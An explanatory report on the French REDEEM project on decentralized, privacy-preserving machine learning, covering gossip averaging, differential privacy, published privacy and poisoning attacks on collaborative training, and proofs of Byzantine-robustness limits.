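# REDEEM: the French research project on resilient, decentralized and privacy-preserving machine learning

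## The project, its partners and the problem it studies

REDEEM is a French public research project on decentralized machine learning, in which many people or organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. Its teams study what goes wrong when some participants try to read the others' data or corrupt the shared model, and they design methods that withstand these attacks. The project is part of PEPR IA, France's national research programme on artificial intelligence. France 2030, a state investment plan, funds it through the Agence Nationale de la Recherche (ANR), the national research funding agency. Cédric Gouy-Pailler, who heads a laboratory at the CEA, the French atomic and alternative energies commission, coordinates the project.

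The CEA runs PEPR IA jointly with the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, and Inria, the national institute for computer science. They launched it on 25 March 2024 with €73 million over six years and nine initial projects, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle, un grand programme de recherche* (2024). The nine consortia had received their contracts in autumn 2023, according to *PEPR IA* by LISN, a computer science laboratory whose staff helped to set up the programme. Slides from CNRS (2024) list REDEEM among the projects on trust and report about €43 million for the nine projects together, with the rest going to recruitment chairs and later calls. REDEEM's project page gives no budget, dates or headcount.

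### The teams and their plan

REDEEM's *Resilient, Decentralized, and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, the project's main page, names six partner teams and one associate that takes part without any budget.

| Team | Institution | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| DRIM | LIRIS, a CNRS laboratory in Lyon | Resilient and privacy-preserving distributed systems |
| Distributed AI | CEA | Robustness to attacks, privacy in learning |
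| Distributed Systems | CEA | Consensus algorithms, by which separate machines reach agreement |
| MAGNET | Inria | Decentralized optimization and privacy techniques |
| ARGO | Inria | Theoretical analysis, scalable decentralized algorithms |
| SIMPAS | École Polytechnique | Optimization under privacy and communication constraints |
| Miles (unfunded associate) | LAMSADE | Game theory and machine learning |

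The project has three objectives. The first, which does not consider attackers, is to find optimization methods that work at large scale and without labelled data, on networks whose links change during training, and among participants with different computing power and data. The second is to protect against spying with differential privacy and encryption, develop algorithms that tolerate malicious participants, and use game theory to manage selfish ones. The third is to combine these methods and determine how much performance a system loses when it is made resilient and private under practical constraints.

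Six work packages divide the labour:

- WP0: project management and dissemination
- WP1: system design, identification of threats, evaluation frameworks
- WP2: decentralized algorithms without adversaries
- WP3: defences against privacy attacks and malicious participants
- WP4: combined strategies and the theoretical trade-offs between goals
- WP5: efficient prototypes and large-scale validation

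REDEEM has promised open-source tools and libraries, demonstrators, and contributions to European AI standards on decentralized and secure learning. Its technical targets also include efficient training of extremely large models spread across peers, personalized learning, and protocols robust to both privacy breaches and malicious nodes. The last target is difficult because a defence against privacy breaches can interfere with a defence against malicious nodes.

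### From one database to a network of peers

In centralized training, one operator collects everyone's data and fits the model. Federated learning, which Google first promoted, leaves the data where it is. A server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant improves it on its own records and returns the change, called an update. The server then averages the updates and starts the next round. Gouy-Pailler (2025), in *Federated and decentralized Learning*, writes that federated and decentralized training support "data minimization by design", since the raw records stay with the participants.

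The server remains a weak spot because everything depends on it. *A federated learning approach with distributed multi-source domain adaptation*, from CEA-List, the CEA's institute for digital systems, also cites cybersecurity risk and data transmission overhead. Decentralized learning removes the server. Participants train locally and exchange model parameters with one another over a network of any shape, called the communication graph, until their models converge.

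Gossip is a common way to replace the server's averaging. Suppose four hospitals form a ring, each linked to two neighbours, and each hospital's model is a single number for simplicity. After training on their own patients, the hospitals have the numbers 3, 6, 12 and 9, in order around the ring. In each round of gossip, every hospital sends its number to both neighbours, then replaces it with the average of its own number and the two it received. After one round, the first hospital has (3 + 6 + 9)/3 = 6, and the others have 7, 9 and 8. The average over the ring is still 7.5, but the gap between the highest and lowest numbers has fallen from 9 to 3. A second round reduces it to 1. With further rounds, all four numbers approach 7.5, although no hospital ever sees all four starting numbers.

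Actual training alternates averaging with learning. In one common form of decentralized stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the model of participant *i* after round *t* is

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [xⱼ(t) − η gⱼ(t)]

where xⱼ is participant *j*'s model and gⱼ is its gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest, estimated on a sample of its own data. The step size η sets how far each participant moves against that gradient. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share that *i* gives to *j*'s model, and it is zero where the graph has no link; in the hospital ring every nonzero weight is 1/3. The shape of the graph matters a good deal. If every participant talks to every other with equal weights, one round produces the exact average, while in a long ring information from the far side needs many rounds to arrive. Dense graphs cost more messages, though, and each participant shows its model to more strangers.

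### Participants who spy and participants who sabotage

A curious participant follows the protocol exactly but studies what it receives to learn about other participants' data. Storing records locally does not prevent this. IRISA, a computer science laboratory in Rennes, notes that both federated and decentralized learning are vulnerable to membership inference (telling whether a given record was in the training data) and to reconstruction of the data.

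An update can reveal the record it was computed from. Suppose the model predicts y as w·x + b, and a participant computes its gradient from a single record (x, y) with the squared error ½(w·x + b − y)². The gradient with respect to b is the error, e = w·x + b − y, and the gradient with respect to w is e times x. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the second by the first and recover x exactly, unless the error is zero. This is the simplest form of gradient reconstruction. Updates that mix many records, or that follow several local steps, are harder to invert.

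A Byzantine participant, by contrast, may send anything. Malice is one possible cause, but LIRIS's *Thesis of Ousmane Touat*, the description of a doctoral project at the partner laboratory in Lyon, also lists crashed hardware, buggy software, slow communications and corrupt data. Assuming the worst behaviour covers all of these, since a method that survives the most damaging possible message also survives an accident. According to the same description, Byzantine resilience in decentralized learning arguably rested on "fragile foundations" when the project began, with techniques that were hard to prove correct and assumptions too unrealistic to allow fair comparison.

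Plain averaging has no resilience to hostile participants. Suppose four honest participants send the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a hostile fifth sends 100. The mean is then 20.8, about 19 times the largest honest value. In this kind of attack, called a poisoning attack, the attacker can give the mean any value m by sending 5m − 4. Sending −9, for example, makes the mean −1, which reverses the direction of learning. The median of the five updates in this example is 1.0, whatever the fifth participant sends.

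Rules such as the median are called robust aggregation rules, and each has a breakdown point, the number or share of Byzantine participants beyond which its guarantee fails. The median of five values tolerates two. If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two attackers send 100, the median is 1.1, which is still an honest value. If a third attacker replaces an honest participant, the median becomes 100. On a communication graph, robustness also depends on how many of each participant's neighbours are Byzantine. In a ring of a hundred hospitals where each takes the median of its own value and its two neighbours', two Byzantine hospitals can dictate the model of an honest hospital between them, although they make up only 2% of the network.

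Robustness also has a drawback when participants honestly differ. If three hospitals report 1 and two report 5 because they treat different patients, the mean is 2.6, but the median is 1, the same as if all five had reported 1. No rule can reliably distinguish an unusual hospital from a dishonest one using the numbers alone. Differences between participants, which complicate learning under REDEEM's first objective, therefore also make it harder to defend against dishonest participants under its second.

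### Limits on what a message reveals

Differential privacy puts a number on how much a released result can depend on any one person. Let M be a randomized procedure, such as training with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

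When ε is small, the distribution of outputs is almost the same whichever dataset was used. If δ is zero and an output has a 10% chance of appearing without a given patient's record, its chance with the record is at most about 11% at ε = 0.1 and about 27% at ε = 1. The δ term adds a small allowance to that limit. The guarantee holds whatever the observer's computing power or outside knowledge, which is much of its appeal. It still allows a model to reveal general facts. For example, a model may show that smoking causes cancer, which has implications for smokers who never took part.

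The protection comes from noise, and in decentralized learning the total amount depends on how participants add it. Suppose a hundred participants want the sum of their values, each between 0 and 1, and the chosen ε and δ require noise with standard deviation σ. Under local differential privacy, each participant trusts nobody and adds the full σ to its own message. The variances of independent noise add up, so the sum carries noise with standard deviation 10σ. Under distributed differential privacy, each participant adds only σ/10, and the sum carries σ, as if a trusted curator had added the noise once. A single message with so little noise is poorly protected, so the method works only if nobody can see individual messages. The protection is also weaker than intended if some participants drop out or don't add their share of the noise.

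Noise can make models much less useful. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Machine Learning* (2020), ANR's summary of the earlier French project PRIDE, states that the decentralized algorithms of the time could not learn useful models under differential privacy.

Secure multiparty computation supplies the missing cover. It is a family of cryptographic methods by which parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A simple version for sums uses masks that cancel. Anna holds 4, Bilal 7 and Chloé 10. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: say 50 for Anna and Bilal, 20 for Anna and Chloé, 30 for Bilal and Chloé. In each pair the first adds the number and the second subtracts it. Anna sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74, Bilal sends 7 − 50 + 30 = −13, and Chloé sends 10 − 20 − 30 = −40. The three messages add up to 21, the true sum. (Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range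 and let the arithmetic wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that a masked message by itself carries no information about the input.)

This kind of cryptography hides the inputs but not what the result reveals about them. If Anna and Bilal share their numbers, which add up to 11, they can subtract that from the total of 21 to get Chloé's number. Differential privacy limits such inferences, so the two techniques complement each other. *Secure Decentralized Learning*, an internship proposal from IP Paris, is about combining them.

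The masks also interfere with robust aggregation. Bilal's message of −13 looks nothing like his value of 7, so nobody can take a useful median of masked messages or spot an outlier among them. Heavier cryptography can compute a median in secret, but it takes more time and network traffic. Noise also widens the spread of honest updates, which makes a careful attacker harder to detect. WP4, which covers trade-offs, deals with conflicts like these.

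### Publications and meetings

REDEEM's *Publications* list has 35 entries, 20 dated 2025 and 15 dated 2024. Two titles appear twice, once with a venue and once without, so there are 33 distinct titles. The list has categories for journal articles, book chapters, manuscripts, conference papers and theses. Some papers appeared at leading conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning in both years.

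The list does not sort the work by objective. Judging roughly by title, about a dozen entries concern algorithms, statistics or graphs without considering an attacker, and another dozen concern privacy, from attacks on federated training to private recommender systems. Five deal with Byzantine or poisoning attacks, including three on robust gossip by the same three authors. The rest include a survey and two shared resources: a dataset of social network graphs and a set of test problems for cooperating agents. By this count, the third objective, which includes large-scale validation, has the fewest entries so far.

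Work listed on the project site was not necessarily funded by REDEEM alone. In one case, CEA-List explicitly credits the REDEEM grant for De-FedDaDiL, a serverless method for adapting models to new kinds of data. But the researchers draw on several programmes at once. In the talk *Open Challenged in Decentralized (edge) AI*, Ben Mokhtar (2025), the head of the DRIM team, mentions research under the national cloud programme as well as PEPR IA, and a joint laboratory with a blockchain company. Some of the 2024 papers must also have been under way before the consortium got its contract in autumn 2023, given how long conferences take to review and publish.

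REDEEM announced its "first results" for the first PEPR IA Days, the programme's general meeting, at CentraleSupélec near Paris on 18–20 March 2025. Earlier that month, at an industry event on embedded AI, the coordinator ran a matchmaking session with a start-up that deploys federated systems (Gouy-Pailler, 2025, *REDEEM Project at Les Rencontres de l’IA Embarquée*). The project's researchers met in Annecy on 24–25 September 2025. Several talks addressed privacy and Byzantine faults together, including one on federated averaging when the aggregators themselves may be Byzantine.

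A workshop in Rennes on 3 February 2026 brought together REDEEM and two projects from other national programmes, IPoP on privacy and SSF-ML-DH on machine learning in healthcare. The agenda in Gouy-Pailler and Ben Mokhtar's *Atelier aux Transnumériques 2026* covers privacy proofs, auditing tools and a Python package for private decentralized learning. PEPR IA held its second general meeting in Rennes on 22–24 June 2026, announcing it as a review of the first nine projects. PEPR IA's timetable, *Planning*, lists a keynote on decentralized learning by Anne-Marie Kermarrec of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and a 90-minute session on distributed AI, but doesn't name the projects in that session.

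## Experiments that attack collaborative learning

Several REDEEM papers report attacks on collaborative learning that measure how much it reveals about data that stay with their owners. The attackers in these experiments are curious rather than Byzantine.

### Membership inference in gossip networks

Removing the server takes away the one party that sees every update, but it also means that participants show their models to one another. Pasquini and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, tested both arrangements and found decentralized learning at least as vulnerable as federated learning. Ji and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Both groups worked mainly with fixed communication graphs, although practical peer-to-peer systems often reshuffle their links. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of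 Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, therefore varied the graph itself. (The same study appears on REDEEM's publication list as *Scrutinizing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*.)

Their attack relies on the fact that a model is usually more confident about records it has trained on. The attacker runs a record through a participant's model and computes

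M = −(1 − p) log p − Σ q log(1 − q)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and the sum runs over the probabilities q of the wrong labels. With two labels, M is 0.0002 if the model gives the correct one 99%, and 0.41 if it gives it 60%. The attacker guesses that records scoring below some threshold were in the training data.

Touat and colleagues simulated 150 participants (60 in the most demanding experiments) and trained small neural networks on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST) and on Purchase100, a table of shopping records. The simulated attacker sees every participant's model at regular intervals. The researchers also set the attacker's threshold using the victim's own training data, which no real attacker would have, so the results are an upper limit for this type of attack. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

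They first changed how participants mix their models. In standard gossip learning, a participant sends its model to one random neighbour, which averages it with its own and trains immediately. In their variant, Send-All-Merge-Once, each participant stores the models it receives, averages them all at once, trains, and sends the result to all its neighbours. When each participant had five neighbours, the variant's best test accuracy ranged from 35.4% to 88.4% across the four datasets, compared with 29.9% to 82.6% for standard gossip. The attack's accuracy at those points was similar, at 62.7–92.9% under the variant and 63.5–94.1% under standard gossip. The variant mostly improves the model with about the same leakage, but it requires more messages.

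Changing the graph had a larger effect. The researchers gave each participant only two neighbours and compared a fixed graph with one in which participants kept swapping places at random.

| Range across the four datasets | Fixed graph | Changing graph |
|---|---|---|
| Best test accuracy of the models | 15.8–76.4% | 30.4–80.9% |
| Accuracy of the attack | 72.0–98.8% | 67.0–94.6% |
| Members identified when at most 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged | 2.0–91.8% | 2.0–20.3% |

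The last row matters most to a victim, because an attacker who rarely raises false alarms can act on its guesses. Having more neighbours also helped. On CIFAR-10, a changing graph with 10 neighbours did about as well as a fixed graph with 25, and its participants sent 2.5 times fewer models.

Touat and colleagues attribute these effects to mixing, since a model averaged with many others carries fewer traces of one participant's data. The speed of mixing depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averaging weights. Each round of gossip multiplies the participants' distance from the overall average by at most λ₂. In the ring of four hospitals described earlier, λ₂ is 1/3, which is why the gap between their numbers fell from 9 to 3 and then to 1. In a single ring of 150 participants, λ₂ is about 0.9994, so some differences shrink by only 0.06% a round. Simulations showed that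 random swaps greatly speed up mixing, but they did not include local training, which keeps adding new traces.

Mixing was not enough when participants held different kinds of data. On Purchase100, a strong label imbalance cut the best test accuracy from 77.4% to 52.4% and made the attack more accurate throughout training. A changing graph only partly offset these effects. Models that overfit early and memorized their training data also stayed vulnerable, even after their performance on new data improved.

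Adding differential privacy reduced both leakage and model quality. Models trained on a changing graph with ε = 50 were more accurate and less vulnerable to the attack than models trained on a fixed graph with ε = 25, even though a smaller ε gives a stronger formal guarantee. Both guarantees are weak because the privacy bound grows as e^ε, and e²⁵ is already about 72 billion.

### Reconstructing records from gradients

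Unlike membership inference, which requires a candidate record to test, gradient reconstruction needs only the update and the model. In the earlier example of a linear model trained on one record, the attacker recovers the input by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, so a weight gradient of (0.2, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.1 give the input (2, 5).

Larger networks usually call for a search. *DRAUN* (2025), a paper on attacks against systems that delete data from trained models, traces the standard method to Zhu and colleagues. It works as follows:

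1. The attacker, who has the same model as the victim, invents a random record and label.
2. It computes the gradient that the model would produce on them.
3. It measures the distance between this gradient and the one the victim sent.
4. It adjusts the record and label to reduce the distance, then returns to step 2.

If the search succeeds, the invented image gradually turns into the victim's. Later researchers added a penalty for noisy images and found that they could calculate the labels directly from the gradient of the model's linear layer, so they only had to search for the image.

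Batches make this harder because the participant sends an average of the records' gradients. Suppose the batch has two records, (2, 5) with a bias gradient of 0.1 and (4, 1) with a bias gradient of 0.3. The averaged weight gradient is (0.7, 0.4) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives (3.5, 2), which is neither record.

A participant reveals less when it takes several local training steps before replying, as in federated averaging, the usual form of federated learning. The server can compute the sum of the participant's gradients from the model it sent out and the model it got back. But the participant computed every gradient after the first on an intermediate model that the server never received, often with a different batch. Song, Wang and Zuazua (2023) estimated those missing models by interpolation in *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction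 Attack in Federated Learning*. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of gradient leakage, experiments also differ from practice because many attacks had targeted models specially initialized or designed to leak.

REDEEM's researchers at the CEA worked on the problem of local steps. In *Extending the Scope of Gradient Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Averaging* (2024), Jobic, Mayoue and colleagues ran four leading attacks against federated averaging on CIFAR-100, using a very basic network and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The participant's step size had little effect on the attacks. Contrary to a common belief, the risk did not necessarily fall as training went on, so joining late doesn't guarantee a participant's safety. In *Regularizing Gradient Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Averaging* (2025), Jobic, Mayoue and Tucci Piergiovanni made such attacks more effective on images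 with a new regularizer, an extra term in the search that steers it away from implausible candidates.

Other groups have kept improving the attacks since 2024. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targets realistic federated settings. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (USENIX Security 2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues found that existing attacks were sensitive to how the model was initialized and often produced coarse images. They designed an attack to fix both problems. *No More Guessing* (2026) introduces an attack with verifiable results. Verification would matter in practice because an attacker without the original cannot easily tell a correct reconstruction from a plausible but wrong one.

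### Salaries and other numerical labels

Most of this research concerns classification, where labels are categories. In regression the label is a number, and it may be the most sensitive part of the record, as when companies train a model to predict salaries. Leprovost, Jobic and Mayoue, in *Label Leakage from Regression Models Gradients in Federated Learning*, derived an exact formula for a batch of one:

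y = w · (∇w / ∇b) + b − ∇b / 2

Here w and b are the weights and bias of the model's last layer, and ∇w and ∇b are their gradients. The division recovers the input to that layer, applying w and b to that input gives the model's prediction, and ∇b/2 is the prediction's error. For the gradients above, if w = (1, 0.4) and b = 1, the prediction is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the error is 0.05, so the true label is 4.95, or $49,500 if the unit is $10,000.

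For larger batches, of 40 employees divided into four groups by diploma, they tried to recover only each group's mean salary. They assumed the server had similar data on other people and ran it through the model to estimate how each group contributes to the gradient. Over 100 batches, a regularized version of the attack had the lowest error. The setting favours the attacker because the participant takes only one training step. A group mean also exposes less than an individual salary. Jobic, Mayoue and Tucci Piergiovanni presented another paper in 2025, *Label Leakage in Regression Federated Learning Using Cryptographic Tools*.

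In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025) inferred sensitive attributes of the participants' records. Their attacks worked especially well when participants held dissimilar data, which fits the finding of Touat and colleagues that unequal data increase leakage.

### Data from participants who are not neighbours

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, a study funded outside REDEEM, that being far from an attacker in a decentralized network often does not protect participants, even though others mix their contributions many times before the attacker sees them.

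The ring of hospitals with the numbers 3, 6, 12 and 9 shows how their attack works. In the first round, the hospital with 3 receives 6 and 9 from its neighbours. In the second, the neighbour that started with 6 sends its new value, 7. The first hospital knows that 7 is the average of 3, 6 and the number of the hospital opposite, so that number must be 3 × 7 − 3 − 6 = 12. In general, every message gives the attacker one linear equation in the private values, and the attacker solves these equations for as many of the values as it can. It has to know the graph and the averaging weights, but with those it can work out before the protocol starts whose values it will recover.

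Training is harder to attack than averaging because each round brings new gradients. El Mrini and colleagues treated each participant's gradient as roughly constant, estimated it by least squares, and applied gradient reconstruction. They placed 31 participants in a line with the attacker at one end. With a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-10, the attacker obtained informative images from participants up to 28 links away. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the maximum distance was 26 links.

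These results depend on conditions that favour the attack. Each participant had a single record, and the step size was tiny (10⁻⁶ in the MNIST test), which kept the gradients stable. Larger steps weaken the attack. Secure aggregation between neighbours does not necessarily stop it, because a sum of values still gives a linear equation.

El Mrini and colleagues also note that a changing graph could make reconstruction easier, since attackers meet more direct neighbours over time. Touat and colleagues can't measure this effect in their experiments, because their attacker sees every model whether the graph changes or not. Their advice to keep reshuffling the links is well supported as a defence against an observer of the whole network, but less so against a few curious participants.

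### Communities of interest in recommender systems

An attacker may be able to learn people's interests without their exact records. In *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems*, Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2023) looked for people with particular interests. The paper credits REDEEM and appeared at a conference in 2025. In one test, the server of a federated place-recommendation system picked out three users from their models alone. At least 68% of these users' daily visits were to health-related places, compared with 6.7% for users overall.

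The attacker chooses a list of items, such as clinics or political videos, and calculates the average score that each user's model gives them. It then ranks the users and takes the top 50. Models received at different stages of training are hard to compare, so the attacker scores a running average of each user's models. The attack needs little computation because it works without training a large attack model.

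Belal and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings from MovieLens (943 users) and on check-ins from Foursquare (1,083) and Gowalla (718). They counted how many of the 50 users named by the attack were among the 50 whose histories best matched the list. The table gives the average proportion the attack got right for a standard recommendation model on MovieLens, where random guessing would get 5.3%. In the last column, users share all of the model except the part that describes them.

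| Attacker | Users share full models | Users keep their own part |
|---|---|---|
| Federated server | 57.4% | 39.4% |
| One gossip participant | 14.6% | 14% |
| 5% of participants, colluding | 24.8% | 11.3% |
| 10% of participants, colluding | 31% | 12.8% |
| 20% of participants, colluding | 45% | 16% |

Gossip learning resists this attack much better than federated learning with a central server, mainly because a participant attacking alone meets only some of the others and receives their models at different stages of training. Collusion between attackers removes much of that advantage, unless users keep their own part of the model private. The attack was also weaker against a model with a harder task. Even with the server as attacker, it found only 18.4% of the community on Foursquare and 32% on Gowalla.

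Keeping part of the model private lowered the quality of the standard model's recommendations by 8.5% to 16% in the federated system and by 1% to 46.5% with gossip. Differential privacy lowered quality far more. In the federated system, quality fell by a factor of 2.92 even at ε = 100, which offers no meaningful formal protection. With gossip and ε = 1,000, it fell by a factor of 2.4, and the attacker still found 11.2% of the community.

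### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a leak exists under the conditions of the test, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is no leak, because a better attack may succeed on the same messages. When Belal and colleagues looked for communities in the federated MovieLens system, a membership inference attack found at most 36% of community members, while their own method found 57%, so a test using only membership inference would have underestimated the leak.

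Averages can also understate the risk to the most vulnerable people. Touat and colleagues planted mislabelled records, which models tend to memorize, and in the worst cases the attacker identified all of them while wrongly flagging at most 1% of other records. Changing the graph helped substantially on Purchase100 but only slightly on most of the other datasets. Such experiments can reveal leaks, but ruling out attacks that nobody has tried yet takes a mathematical proof.

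## Proofs of what can be guaranteed

A theorem's practical value depends on whether a real network meets its assumptions. REDEEM's researchers have proved results for learning among honest participants, for averaging when some participants are Byzantine, and for averaging when some are curious.

### Generalization without attackers

A model's generalization error is the gap between its average loss on new data and its average loss on its training data. Sun, Li and Wang (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, concluded that decentralization makes training less stable, which tends to widen this gap. For convex losses, their upper bound on the gap was of order T/(mn) + T/ρ, where m participants hold n records each and train for T steps. The spectral gap ρ is close to zero when information spreads slowly through the graph. The second term doesn't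 shrink when participants have more data, and it becomes infinite if the graph is disconnected.

Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*, proved that the second term is unnecessary. (They posted the first version in June 2023, before REDEEM got its contract, and credit both PRIDE and REDEEM.) They studied a form of decentralized SGD in which each participant averages models and computes its gradient at the same time:

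xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − η gᵢ(t)

In the form given earlier, participants take the gradient step and then average. Richards and Rebeschini had already shown in 2020 that the bound for this form does not depend on the graph.

The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, that its slope never exceeds L, and that the slope changes at a rate of at most β. The averaging weights that each participant gives must sum to 1, and so must the weights that it receives. The step size η can be at most 2/β times the smallest weight that any participant gives its own model. Then every participant's final model satisfies

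|E[loss on new data − loss on training data]| ≤ 2L²ηT/(mn)

With 20 participants holding 100 records each, L = 1, η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.01. The bound is the same as the known one for ordinary SGD on the pooled records, including the constants, and does not depend on the graph.

To prove it, Le Bars and colleagues compared two training runs whose data differ in a single record. The participant who holds that record draws it with probability 1/n in each round. When it does, its gradient step can push the two runs apart by at most 2ηL. Other gradient steps never widen the difference, because on a smooth convex loss, short steps from two different points don't move them further apart. Gossip spreads the difference around the network without increasing its total. Averaged over all the participants who might hold the record, each model therefore receives 1/m of the difference,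 whatever the shape of the graph. Earlier proofs required all the models to stay close to their common average, which they don't do on a poorly connected graph.

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they again found a bound that does not depend on the graph, though it is somewhat weaker than the one for centralized SGD. They also found a mistake in the corresponding proof by Sun and colleagues, which divides one term by mn instead of n.

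The bound holds even if participants never communicate. However, a model can have a small generalization error by doing equally badly on training data and new data. To fit everyone's data, participants still need a connected communication graph, and a sparse graph requires more rounds.

The actual error can still depend on the graph when the bound is the same for all graphs, because the bound has to cover the worst possible loss and data. Le Bars and colleagues derived a finer bound for convex losses that does depend on the graph, and simulated 20 participants learning to separate two classes. When each participant had one record, so that sampling added no noise to its gradients, the graph strongly affected the generalization error, which was smallest when participants never communicated. With ten records each, the graph made less difference. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in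 Decentralized SGD* (2026) extends this work to bounds that hold with high probability instead of on average. Its stability result for convex losses again includes a term for the graph's mixing speed.

### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate

In the ring of hospitals that take medians, two Byzantine neighbours were enough to control an honest hospital. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) looked for the corresponding limit for any graph and method. REDEEM funded the work, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

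The Byzantine participants know everything, collude, and can send each neighbour a different message. The honest participants try to agree on the average of their own starting values. A method is robust on a graph if it reduces their mean squared distance from that average by some factor r < 1, whatever the starting values and whatever the Byzantine participants send.

The limit depends on two numbers, b and μ₂. If all links have equal weight, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest participant has. The second number, μ₂, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix with each participant's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. It is zero if the honest participants fall into separate groups, and it grows as they become harder to split. It is 2 for a ring of four participants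 and h for h participants who are all linked to one another.

Gaucher and colleagues proved that if 2b ≥ μ₂, no method can be robust on every graph with those values of b and μ₂. An example with six hospitals shows why. The hospitals form three pairs, A, B and C. Each hospital is linked to its partner and to one hospital in each of the other pairs. The honest hospitals know that one pair is Byzantine, but not which one.

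Suppose pair C is Byzantine. The four honest hospitals then form a ring, so μ₂ = 2. Each has one Byzantine neighbour, so b = 1 and the network is exactly at the limit, μ₂ = 2b. Both hospitals in A hold 0 and both in B hold 12, so the honest average is 6. The attackers behave towards A as if they held 0 and towards B as if they held 12.

The hospitals in A hear 12 from B and 0 from C, and cannot tell which pair is lying. If B were the Byzantine pair, the honest hospitals would be A and C, which would all hold 0 and already agree. A robust method would then have to leave them at 0. Since A can't rule this out, it has to stay at 0. For the same reason, B has to stay at 12. All four honest hospitals remain 6 away from the average, no matter how they process the messages.

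Having many honest neighbours doesn't necessarily help. If each pair becomes a fully connected group of 1,000, and each member has one link to each of the other groups, every honest participant has 1,000 honest neighbours and one Byzantine one. The same argument applies because μ₂ is still 2. In a fully connected network, the condition 2b < μ₂ means that fewer than a third of participants can be Byzantine, a limit known since the 1980s.

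A ring of 100 honest hospitals has a μ₂ of about 0.004, so even one Byzantine neighbour puts it far beyond the limit. Some method might still work on this ring, because the theorem guarantees only that some graph with the same b and μ₂ defeats the method. Gaucher and colleagues note that other measures of a graph might justify more tolerance in specific cases. In practice, participants don't know who is Byzantine, so they can't calculate the μ₂ of the honest part without assuming where the attackers are. An attacker who can choose whom to corrupt will look for the participants that keep the graph connected.

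### A rule that comes near the limit

Gaucher and colleagues' general scheme, robust gossip, has each honest participant apply an aggregation rule F to the differences between its own model and its neighbours':

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η F(xᵢ − xⱼ, for all neighbours j)

If F is a plain sum, this is ordinary gossip. The scheme uses differences because robustly averaging the neighbours' models themselves would give a biased result on a sparse graph when participants hold different data.

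The rule has to come close to the sum of the honest differences z, which the participant can't identify:

‖F − Σ z‖² ≤ ρ b Σ ‖z‖²

A smaller ρ means a better rule. If 2ρb < μ₂ and η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of the honest Laplacian, a round of robust gossip multiplies the mean squared distance from the honest average by at most 1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb). In the proof, gossip pulls honest participants together at a rate of at least μ₂, while the harm attackers can do is limited by how much honest neighbours still disagree. The pull outweighs the harm when μ₂ exceeds 2ρb.

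No rule can have ρ below 1, since that would contradict the previous theorem. The new rule, CS₊, achieves ρ = 2 by shortening ("clipping") the longest differences to the length of the 2b-th longest. An older rule, nearest-neighbour averaging, discards the b longest differences and has ρ = 4.

Suppose five honest hospitals hold the values 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14, and all are linked to one another and to one Byzantine hospital. With η = 1/5, the hospital that holds 10 would move to the honest average of 11.2 without the attacker. The table shows its new value after an outrageous lie and after a subtle one.

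| Byzantine message | Plain sum | Discard the longest difference | Clip to the second longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 31.2 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 10.4 |

Discarding gives no error when the false value is extreme. When the false value is a less extreme 7, the method discards the honest 14 and keeps the 7, which gives an error of 1.4. Clipping has an error of 0.8 in both cases. In this network μ₂ = 5 and b = 1, so the guarantee for clipping applies (4b < μ₂) and the one for discarding does not (8b > μ₂).

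The differences between guarantees grow with the network. With 100 honest participants, all linked to one another, the theoretical limit is 49 Byzantine participants. The guarantee for clipping covers 24 and the one for discarding covers 12. An earlier condition by Wu and colleagues, 8b√h ≤ μ₂ for h honest participants, covers only one. Gaucher and colleagues could reach ρ = 1 if the clipping threshold depended on who was Byzantine, but whether any practical rule can reach ρ = 1 is an open question.

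Even below the limit, each round can shift the honest participants' average a little, and the shifts add up. After many rounds the honest participants are sure to agree, but on a poorly connected graph they may agree on a value further from the true average than their starting values were. When they train a model this way, more training does not remove all the error, and the bound on the remaining error grows with the differences between participants' data.

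### Testing the rule with a new attack

An earlier attack, Dissensus, is designed to maximize disagreement between neighbours after the next round. Gaucher and colleagues designed Spectral Heterogeneity, an attack with a longer horizon. It uses the eigenvector for μ₂, which shows where the honest graph is easiest to cut in two, and pushes the two halves in opposite directions.

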